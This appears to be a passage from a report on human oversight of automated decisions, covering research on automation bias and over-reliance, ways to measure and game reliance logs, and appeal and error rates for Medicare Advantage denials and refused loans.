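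In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed research on whether people rely on AI when they should. They narrowed 729 search results to 22 peer-reviewed studies with objective measures and found three ways of defining the problem.

Ten studies count every wrong output that a person ends up following as over-reliance. By that definition, the official in the example over-relied on 34 of 40 wrong outputs, or 85%. Another ten use the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which leaves out cases where the person had made the same mistake alone. Excluding the official's 16 such files gives 18 of 24, or 75%. A regulator that capped over-reliance at 80% would fail the official under the first definition but pass them under the second.

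The remaining two studies look at whether the technology's influence helps or harms the decision. They call a switch from a wrong answer to a correct output "beneficial over-reliance", although the same switch is appropriate under the first definition.

The studies also provide little evidence about experienced officials, because 20 of the 22 used novices. Seven used simulated AI, and most measured reliance in single encounters rather than as it developed over time. Thirteen reported over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance, so people who reject good advice have been studied less.

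Asking people for a judgement before they see the AI output may change their behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people make no such independent judgement in many real decisions, and that they may cling to their first guess. If an agency's software shows the output as soon as an officer opens a file, a test that hides it at first could understate the officer's usual reliance.

A result may not carry over to a new version of the system. In von Felten and colleagues' own experiment, 46 people used an AI tool to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. If the tool's training data contained too many dengue cases, participants were worse at judging when to rely on it.

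### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

A 2019 experiment by Green and Chen gave an early reason to doubt human review. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations made better predictions about defendants than those who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. The recommendations reduced false alarms about both black and white defendants, but their effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

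Later experiments have separated the effects of good and bad advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%. The suggestions were simulated, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

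People can over-rely on AI and still benefit from it on average. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared participants' readings of radiographic images before and after they saw AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. Assuming these effects stayed constant, the feedback would help on average if it was right in more than about 26% of cases, or 42% for students, but patients whose images the AI misread would still be worse off.

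Some errors give a reviewer little reason to look closer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Participants often felt highly confident but missed the silent defects, because their checks were too general or they misread the evidence. An officer who finds nothing odd in Marie's file is in a similar position, since the fact missing from it is in her payroll record.

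Reviewers can also reject advice for bad reasons. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, a second had a system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

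The professionals were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, and their oversight didn't stop the biased system from discriminating. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. In an earlier account of the experiment, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) noted that participants largely ignored the advice. An auditor who saw only their override rates might have concluded they were exercising independent judgement. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

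### Field studies and override rates

Results from real institutions are less dramatic. *Man and machine* describes a trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the US pretrial tool, in which judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates in predicting reoffending did not differ significantly from those of a control group. Many judges may therefore have reached the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% figure is a poor measure of reliance. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) finds that in earlier field studies, professional judgement commonly softened the effects that researchers would expect from studying the model alone.

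Human judgement does not always improve decisions. When Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, the expected gains in public safety did not appear. Stevenson and Doleac found that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict when judges would depart from the advice.

The strongest evidence that reviewers can add value comes from US child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in one county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later enter foster care. They were free to ignore the score but used it in at least 73% of those decisions.

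Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families as before. The teams did not simply investigate more high-scoring children. Their discussion notes suggest the score drew their attention to facts it didn't capture, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they had to simulate that comparison because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible.

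Unlike the radiologists in the mammography experiment, the social workers had information that the algorithm didn't, knew what went into the score, and discussed each case together. This fits the conclusion of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A benefits officer with payroll records and time to use them may do well, while one who sees only the travel data probably won't.

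Published override rates vary widely. *Man and machine* cites several studies that found frequent overrides. By contrast, an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure alone can't show whether officers deferred to the system or usually reached the same conclusion independently.

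### Twelve mistaken assumptions about oversight

The VioGén audit is one of many cases in the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which describes 12 common assumptions as too optimistic. Two are about the technology, seven about how people and technology interact, and three about how people behave.

| Group | Assumption | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | The system will work in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
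| Technology | The system will pass unusual cases to a person | It may have no mechanism for doing so |
| Interaction | Automation doesn't influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when AI suggestions were wrong |
| Interaction | A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a reoffending score |
| Interaction | The operator has the authority to decide | Advisers on the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm had no power to change its use |
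| Interaction | People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override an automatic control |
| Interaction | The operator has suitable ways to override the system | Polish employment advisers lacked time, training and clear guidelines |
| Interaction | Explanations improve oversight | Among 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong recommendations led to worse treatment choices |
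| Interaction | Oversight can make up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Behaviour | The operator knows what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in interpreting a violence score |
| Behaviour | The operator is able to do it | A safety driver was watching a show on her phone when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian |
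| Behaviour | The operator has the right intentions | Targets for Australia's Robodebt scheme rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy |

The EDPS chose these examples to illustrate its points, so they don't show how common each failure is. In the car and aircraft examples, people also had only seconds to react. The Polish and Australian cases are closer guides for a benefits office, and a training course on automation bias would not have solved the problem in either. Some Polish managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, and Australian staff could have stopped wrong debt notices but had targets that discouraged it.

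The EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the system is deciding by itself where operators rely heavily on its recommendations. On the three-level scale, the deployer would rate reliance at 3 until it has evidence for a lower level.

### Necessary steps and people who can intervene

An official who must approve every decision exercises no oversight if they click "approve" on every file without thinking. Baum and Laux's distinction between approving an action and vetoing one helps to explain why. They call a person whose approval is necessary "in the loop" and one who can only correct the process "on the loop". In their account, human oversight belongs to the second role and also requires preparation and a real ability to reduce risk.

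Officials often have both roles. Officer 31 has to confirm each stop and is also the person most likely to notice that the travel match keeps failing near the Irish border. Baum and Laux warn that taking part in a process can weaken the critical distance needed to oversee it. One answer is to have someone else look for patterns across cases. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose separate layers of oversight for individual outputs, the system's overall behaviour and compliance with rules. They judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so a deployer couldn't show that its oversight works by counting reviewers.

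The evidence needed depends on the reviewer's role. When a decision requires a person's approval, the agency can record each approval. When a person is allowed to intervene but doesn't, a log can't show whether they checked the case and agreed or never looked at it.

### Tests of remedies

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's output has some of the best experimental support, but it doesn't always work. It is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt people before they accept an answer. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions these methods reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But three such methods did not reduce bias among 373 participants who assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

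Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke suggest in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that a possible reason is that the reviewer and the system still analyse the case separately, so the reviewer has to make sense of a finished answer afterwards. Reviewers may also resist the extra work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the methods that most reduced over-reliance frustrating or cumbersome.

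Five studies with 731 participants, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to Marie's payroll record might meet that condition for her officer, but a page about how the travel match works would not.

A deployer can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Airport security systems insert fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. The EDPS suggests using the same idea for AI oversight. However, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) cautions that planted defects can overstate how many errors reviewers detect. For example, an agency that planted obvious contradictions in its files would learn little about officers' ability to spot missing return flights.

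The evidence for more time and training is less direct. The EDPS cites research in which experiencing system failures during training reduced automation bias, and an aviation study that linked time pressure to uncritical acceptance. It also recommends that two people handle critical decisions, either in sequence or independently. Independent judgement prevents the first person's view from influencing the second, but it takes twice as much staff time.

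Any of these remedies could become less effective over time. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people who received direct answers from AI relied on it more over time. When the AI later gave wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. An officer tested in their first week may therefore do better than they would over the following year.

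### What a deployer could log

A deployer can estimate reliance without knowing the right answers. If officers record a judgement before seeing the AI's output, the deployer can calculate how often they switched to the output when the two differed. In the example of 200 files, they switched in 48 of the 64 cases where the two differed, or 75%. The deployer would still need the right answers to learn whether switching was wise.

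An agency could test reliance more directly by giving the same closed files to two random groups of officers, showing one group the output "probably abroad" and the other "probably resident". If the first group stopped 70% of payments and the second stopped 20%, the output would have changed the result in a net 50% of cases. A difference near zero would suggest reliance 1, and one near 100 points would suggest reliance 3. Regulators would have to choose the cut-offs. Officers might also be more careful if they knew it was a test.

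For daily work, the deployer needs measures it can collect on live cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements. Most logs tend to focus on overrides, which would leave out Marie's case because Officer 31 agreed with the match.

Every measure also gives a deployer a way to make its reliance look lower than it is.

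| Measure | What it helps to show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| First and final judgements | Whether the output changes officers' minds | Officers guess what the system will recommend and record that first |
| Override rate for each type of decision | Whether officers ever depart from the output | A manager sets a quota, or officers override only trivial cases |
| Time spent on each file | Whether a real check was possible | Officers leave files open while they do something else |
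| Other evidence consulted | Whether officers had independent grounds | Officers open a payroll record without reading it |
| Reasons for agreement | Whether officers considered the case | Officers paste in standard text |
| Detection of planted errors | Whether officers can spot a wrong output | The deployer plants obvious errors or warns officers in advance |

Override quotas would be especially harmful. Suppose officers override 40 of a system's 1,000 recommendations, but a regulator expects 100 overrides, so a manager tells them to override another 60 at random. If 90% of those 60 recommendations were correct, the extra overrides would create 54 errors and fix 6, while the agency's oversight would appear to have improved.

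A regulator can make gaming harder by combining several measures and choosing the sample itself. It should also separately examine recommendations that would harm the person. Otherwise, an agency that automatically approves recommendations to stop benefits could hide this among thousands of routine payments that nobody would question.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

Supporters of graded safeguards think a good human check can justify a lower reliance level, while Green and other critics doubt that such checks work. Existing studies don't show who is right about decisions to stop benefits, because most of the experiments used novices or simulated AI, and the child protection trial tested a score that only informed a team.

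A better test would randomly assign live cases at several agencies to officers who work without the output, officers who see it under their normal workload, and officers who judge the case before seeing it and have more time and access to payroll records. The agencies would not stop any payments until researchers had established from separate evidence where the claimant lived. The researchers could then compare the match's recommendations with that evidence to calculate how it would have performed alone, without letting it stop anyone's payments. The trial would need to last long enough for officers to get used to the system.

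Suppose the match is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases. If officers with a normal workload caught 400 of those errors and wrongly rejected 100 correct matches, 200 errors would remain, and the agency would have good reason to set a lower reliance level. If they caught only 50 and rejected the same 100, their review would increase the errors to 550. If the officers with more time and payroll access did no better, the critics would be right about this kind of decision, and an officer's approval should not reduce the safeguards that claimants receive.

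## Do affected people contest decisions, and do explanations help them succeed?

Even if benefits officers caught 400 of a travel match's 500 errors, the families affected by the other 100 would have to challenge the decision to get their payments back. Setting different levels of required contestability is worthwhile only if such challenges correct errors. The best figures come from US health insurance, where patients and their doctors appeal few refusals but win most of the appeals they bring. Explanations can help people decide whether to appeal, but the common kinds can't show that a decision was wrong.

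### How many people appeal and how many win

Private Medicare Advantage plans cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019.

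The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) studied care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for skilled nursing facilities, which help patients recover from an illness or operation. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) adds the inspector general's figures for two kinds of care that cost more. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

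| Denials | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded, at least in part | All denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all care, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

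Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative, requires prior authorization for only a few services. In all these cases a doctor or hospital can help with the appeal, while someone refused a loan usually has no such help.

None of these figures separates decisions that involved AI from the rest. Some insurers use AI to review requests, and a specific allegation concerns naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary. naviHealth processed half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed.

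*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined denials of this kind of care. UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022, while the company was using a naviHealth algorithm called nH Predict, according to a summary of the report in the trade publication Healthcare Dive. The timing doesn't show how far the denials depended on the algorithm. HHS OIG raises another possibility, that insurers gave contractors too little training and oversight.

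Decisions about welfare benefits are harder to compare. HMRC's count of eligible Child Benefit claimants isn't a success rate for appeals, because every claimant had to answer an enquiry or lose the money. HMRC's data match also used no machine learning.

For content moderation, Lyons and colleagues cite Myers West's survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed a platform's decision. Many had trouble finding out how to appeal or never got an answer. The platforms used both people and software to remove posts. The survey counted users rather than decisions, so it doesn't show what share of removals people appeal.

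### Why appeal success is not the error rate

Patients appealed 180 of every 1,000 denials for skilled nursing facilities and won 171 of those appeals, a 95% success rate. That rate doesn't show what share of all the insurers' denials were wrong, because nobody reconsidered the other 820 on appeal. The share would be 17.1% if all 820 were right and 99.1% if all 820 were wrong.

More generally, suppose people appeal a share s of denials, a share w of those appeals succeed, and a share u of the denials that nobody appeals are wrong. If every appeal reaches the right result, then:

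share of denials that are wrong = s × w + (1 − s) × u

Appeal statistics supply s and w but not u, which could be low because people tend to appeal when they have a strong case. The figures for care after a hospital stay fit this explanation, since patients won most often where they appealed least. So do two categories in traditional Medicare. People appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for some hospital outpatient services they appealed 6.6% of denials and won 22.2% of the appeals.

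A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. Insurers may also reverse a denial to keep the case from reaching an independent reviewer, since a loss there can, according to KFF, lower a plan's published quality rating.

Estimating the error rate requires checking denials whether or not anyone appealed them. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and doctors examined the medical records in some. An estimated 13% of the denials met Medicare's coverage rules. By contrast, in 2014–2016 insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed. The gap is wide, although the two figures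 cover different years and the older one includes refusals to pay for care already given.

The same source allows a rough estimate of how many errors appeals correct. In 2018, insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorization requests and reversed 86,193 of the denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials, or 195,000, were wrong, appeals corrected at most 44% of the errors, and less if some reversals followed new paperwork. That is far better than the 7% in the earlier example of a deployer whose victims rarely appeal, but it would still leave more than 100,000 people without care they were entitled to.

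### What an explanation can prove about a refused loan

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* asks what evidence should persuade a lender, by the lender's own standards, to reverse a refusal. It ranks the possible grounds in four levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the applicant can show | Evidence that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this applicant or someone similar | An explanation in which a feature pushes the estimate in the wrong direction |
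| 2. Somewhere contestability | The decision is wrong for this applicant or someone similar | An explanation in which a tiny change reverses the result, or in which the model follows a bad rule |
| 3. Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one that the applicant's true data warrant | Disagreement between equally good models, or proof that the data were wrong |
| 4. Normative contestability | The applicant would in fact repay | New evidence that the model didn't consider |

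The paper's example comes from a set of 1,000 German credit records. The model refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The model was deliberately overcomplicated and got 68% of its test cases right, while approving everyone would have got about 70% right.

The applicant can fairly object that asking for more money shouldn't make a loan safer. LIME, which makes small random changes to a case, confirmed that a larger request raised the model's estimated chance of repayment. But this objection reaches only level 1. If the bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 50%, and the model estimates 30% when the correct figure is 40%, the estimate is wrong but the refusal is still right.

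The near-identical request for 1,382 is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have reversed the result, and it reaches level 2. Two almost identical applications should get the same answer, so the model must be wrong about at least one of them. But it could be wrong about the larger loan. Suppose the true chance of repayment is 20% at 1,344 and 21% at 1,382, while the model estimates 40% and 51%. The bank should then refuse both, and the error the applicant has found is no reason to overturn their own refusal. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the Court of Justice suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, which has the same limit.

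Evidence that equally good models disagree can reach level 3 because it concerns the applicant and not a neighbour. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same data by the same process, all about equally accurate, varying only choices such as the random starting point. Sixty refuse the loan and 40 approve it. If the applicant's data warrant a refusal, 40 of the models are wrong. If they warrant approval, 60 are wrong. A model drawn at random from this process therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant:

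chance of error ≥ min(0.6, 0.4) = 0.4

The bound assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it used. The bank must also choose the 100 models without looking at the applicant's file, or it could pick ones that agree.

The 40% measures how unreliable the process is for this applicant, not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If the data warrant a refusal, the model that refused was right. The disagreement is therefore a good reason for a person to look at the case again, but weak grounds for ordering the bank to lend. Agreement among the models proves little too, since all 100 could have learned the same mistake. In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, all eight setups sometimes chose a topic that the human coders had rejected.

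An applicant has a stronger argument when the data are wrong. Suppose the file lists the applicant as unemployed, and the model approves the loan once someone enters the correct job. A bank that trusts its model then has no reason to keep refusing the loan. To make this argument, the applicant needs to see the data and try the model with different values.

Level 4 is the hardest to reach because nobody knows yet whether the applicant will repay. The closest substitute is evidence outside the model's inputs, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The model has no field for such a document, so someone at the bank has to weigh it. A payslip from Newry would serve the same purpose for Marie, whose travel record was accurate but incomplete.

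A refusal letter would therefore help more if it listed the data used and invited new evidence than if it only explained the model. According to the paper, EU data protection law arguably already entitles people to both. But its results are proofs, and nobody has yet shown that applicants who get this evidence win more often. Training extra models would cost money, and letting people query a model could reveal trade secrets.

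The argument also depends on the lender wanting to correct its mistakes. An insurer that saves money on each denial may not want to. Diakopoulos lists ways operators resist a challenge, including withholding information, blaming their own staff and conceding just enough to gain time. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) would place the burden of proof on the operator, so the bank would have to defend its refusal despite the 40 models that reached a different result.

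### What people want from a challenge process

The 65 submissions that Lyons and colleagues analysed were responses to Australia's 2019 proposal to make contestability one of eight principles for ethical AI. Between them, they asked for a process that would:

- tell people that there had been a decision and that they could challenge it
- explain the decision
- give them a clear and affordable way to request a review
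- have a person carry out the review, ideally someone independent
- lead to a new decision or compensation, with a legal right to enforce it.

Most of this resembles how people already challenge human decisions. The submissions contained little detail about the explanation and none about how someone would lodge a request. Submitters also disagreed about human review. National Australia Bank warned that a person remaking a decision could introduce bias and inconsistency. Most submissions came from companies and academics, so they are weak evidence of what benefit claimants want.

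In a later study of public services, *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts in regulating and designing AI from European universities and public institutions. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. They then discussed a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud, from the viewpoints of the agency and of an invented claimant flagged by the algorithm.

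The interviews revealed a distinction between descriptive explanations, which cover how a system reached its result, and normative ones, which justify the result and the use of the system. For the claimant, a descriptive explanation might be that irregular income raised the fraud score. A normative one would have to defend treating irregular income as a sign of fraud. Experts considered descriptive explanations a poor basis for a challenge because they don't show that the decision was legitimate. The explanation for the refused loan was criticized for a different reason, that it failed to show that the facts were wrong. A claimant may need help both with identifying factual errors and with questioning whether the decision was legitimate.

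The experts also identified cases where no explanation would help, such as a system designed to punish people or one that mostly selects vulnerable groups for checks. Some had never come across the term "contestability" and talked about redress instead.

One expert predicted that institutions that did this properly would "be submerged by requests and contestation". The Medicare figures show no such surge so far, though a simpler process could change that. If the appeal rate in Medicare Advantage had doubled in 2024, insurers would have had about 470,000 more appeals to decide. Whether deciding them would have been a waste depends on how many were justified, which appeal statistics don't show.

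### Perceived fairness and corrected errors

People may value an appeal even if they lose it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* cites research on procedural justice in which people were more willing to accept decisions that went against them when the authority gave reasons they could understand. The paper treats this acceptance as separate from how well a system performs.

Experiments have had mixed results on whether being able to contest an automated decision makes it seem fairer. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested different kinds of appeal against a social media platform's decision, and none made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found that a chance to contest loan decisions made the procedure seem fairer, but they found no evidence that human oversight did.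 Participants in *What's the Appeal?* (2022) thought the fairest kind of review was one by a human in which they could take part.

These results may differ because a loan matters more than a deleted post, or because the studies asked different questions. Taking part in a review also appeals to people because it lets them describe their own situation, which oversight behind the scenes doesn't.

The experiments measured opinions, so they can't show whether appeals correct errors. An agency could listen politely to 100 wrongly refused claimants and reverse five decisions, while another used a curt online form for the same number and reversed 60. The polite agency might still get better ratings and fewer further appeals, and then cite the low number of appeals as proof that its decisions were accurate. A deployer that wants to show its appeals work should therefore report corrected errors separately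 from satisfaction.

### Faults that a single appeal can't reveal

Individual appeals can miss a fault that affects a whole group. HHS OIG found that insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from nursing home residents, compared with 11% from everyone else. A resident can't see that gap from a denial letter, and winning an appeal wouldn't close it. There may be a medical reason for the difference, and HHS OIG wants the regulator to find out whether there is.

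Appeals also favour people with time, money and help. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies care to 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 90% of appeals succeed. If 30% of one group appeal and 5% of the other, appeals correct 270 errors in the first group and only 45 in the second, creating a disparity that the original denials didn't have. The national Medicare data don't record who appealed, so they can't show how often this happens.

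One response is to let organisations complain on people's behalf. Submissions to the Australian government supported class actions for this reason, and Diakopoulos notes that groups can gather more information and keep up pressure for longer. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed also thought collective challenges were more likely to change a system, but that the EU had not explored them enough. However, a group case is a poor substitute for an individual appeal when the need is urgent. A patient who needs a bed the week they leave hospital cannot wait for a case like the nH Predict lawsuit, which began in November 2023.

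The deployer could also review similar cases automatically whenever an appeal succeeds, which the table of minimum safeguards requires if the output determines the result. This works best when the cases share a fault in the data or the rule, such as missing return flights. Denials of medical care are harder to group because each depends on a patient's records. If 820 of 1,000 denials were not appealed, reopening them all would take more than four times as many reviews as the appeals did. An insurer could first review a random 100 of the 820. If five were wrong, it could look for a pattern in those five. If 60 were wrong, it should reopen the rest.

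Appeal figures can also prompt an outside audit. After reporting the 75% reversal rate in 2018, HHS OIG examined its random sample of denials from 2019 and found causes that the appeal figures could not have revealed. Some insurers applied clinical criteria stricter than Medicare's rules. Others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

Correcting those faults has been slow. In 2018 the inspector general also recommended that the regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), make better use of appeal data. CMS had not done so by March 2022, and in June 2026 the inspector general was still asking it to regularly collect data on individual requests. An audit therefore helps people who never appealed only if someone is able and willing to act on its findings.

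### Data that would settle the matter

The regulator is testing the collection of figures on denials and reversals for each plan and type of service in 2026. It expects to require them from 2027, although KFF thinks they will take several years to become available. The figures would show where denials and reversals are concentrated. To find out whether appeals correct AI errors, researchers would also need to know how much each decision relied on AI, the deployer's reason for any reversal, and how many unappealed decisions in a random sample were wrong.

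A trial could then test explanations directly. A deployer would randomly divide the people it had refused into groups and send each group a different notice, and independent experts would determine which refusals were wrong. Suppose each group included 1,000 wrong refusals and the results were as follows.

| Notice | Wrong refusals appealed | Reversed | Success rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
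| An explanation of the model's result | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9% |
| The data used, with a form for new evidence | 300 | 240 | 80% | 24% |

Sending the data and the form would lower the success rate but correct more than twice as many errors. The researchers would also have to count appeals from people who were correctly refused, since those appeals take up staff time and could delay others.
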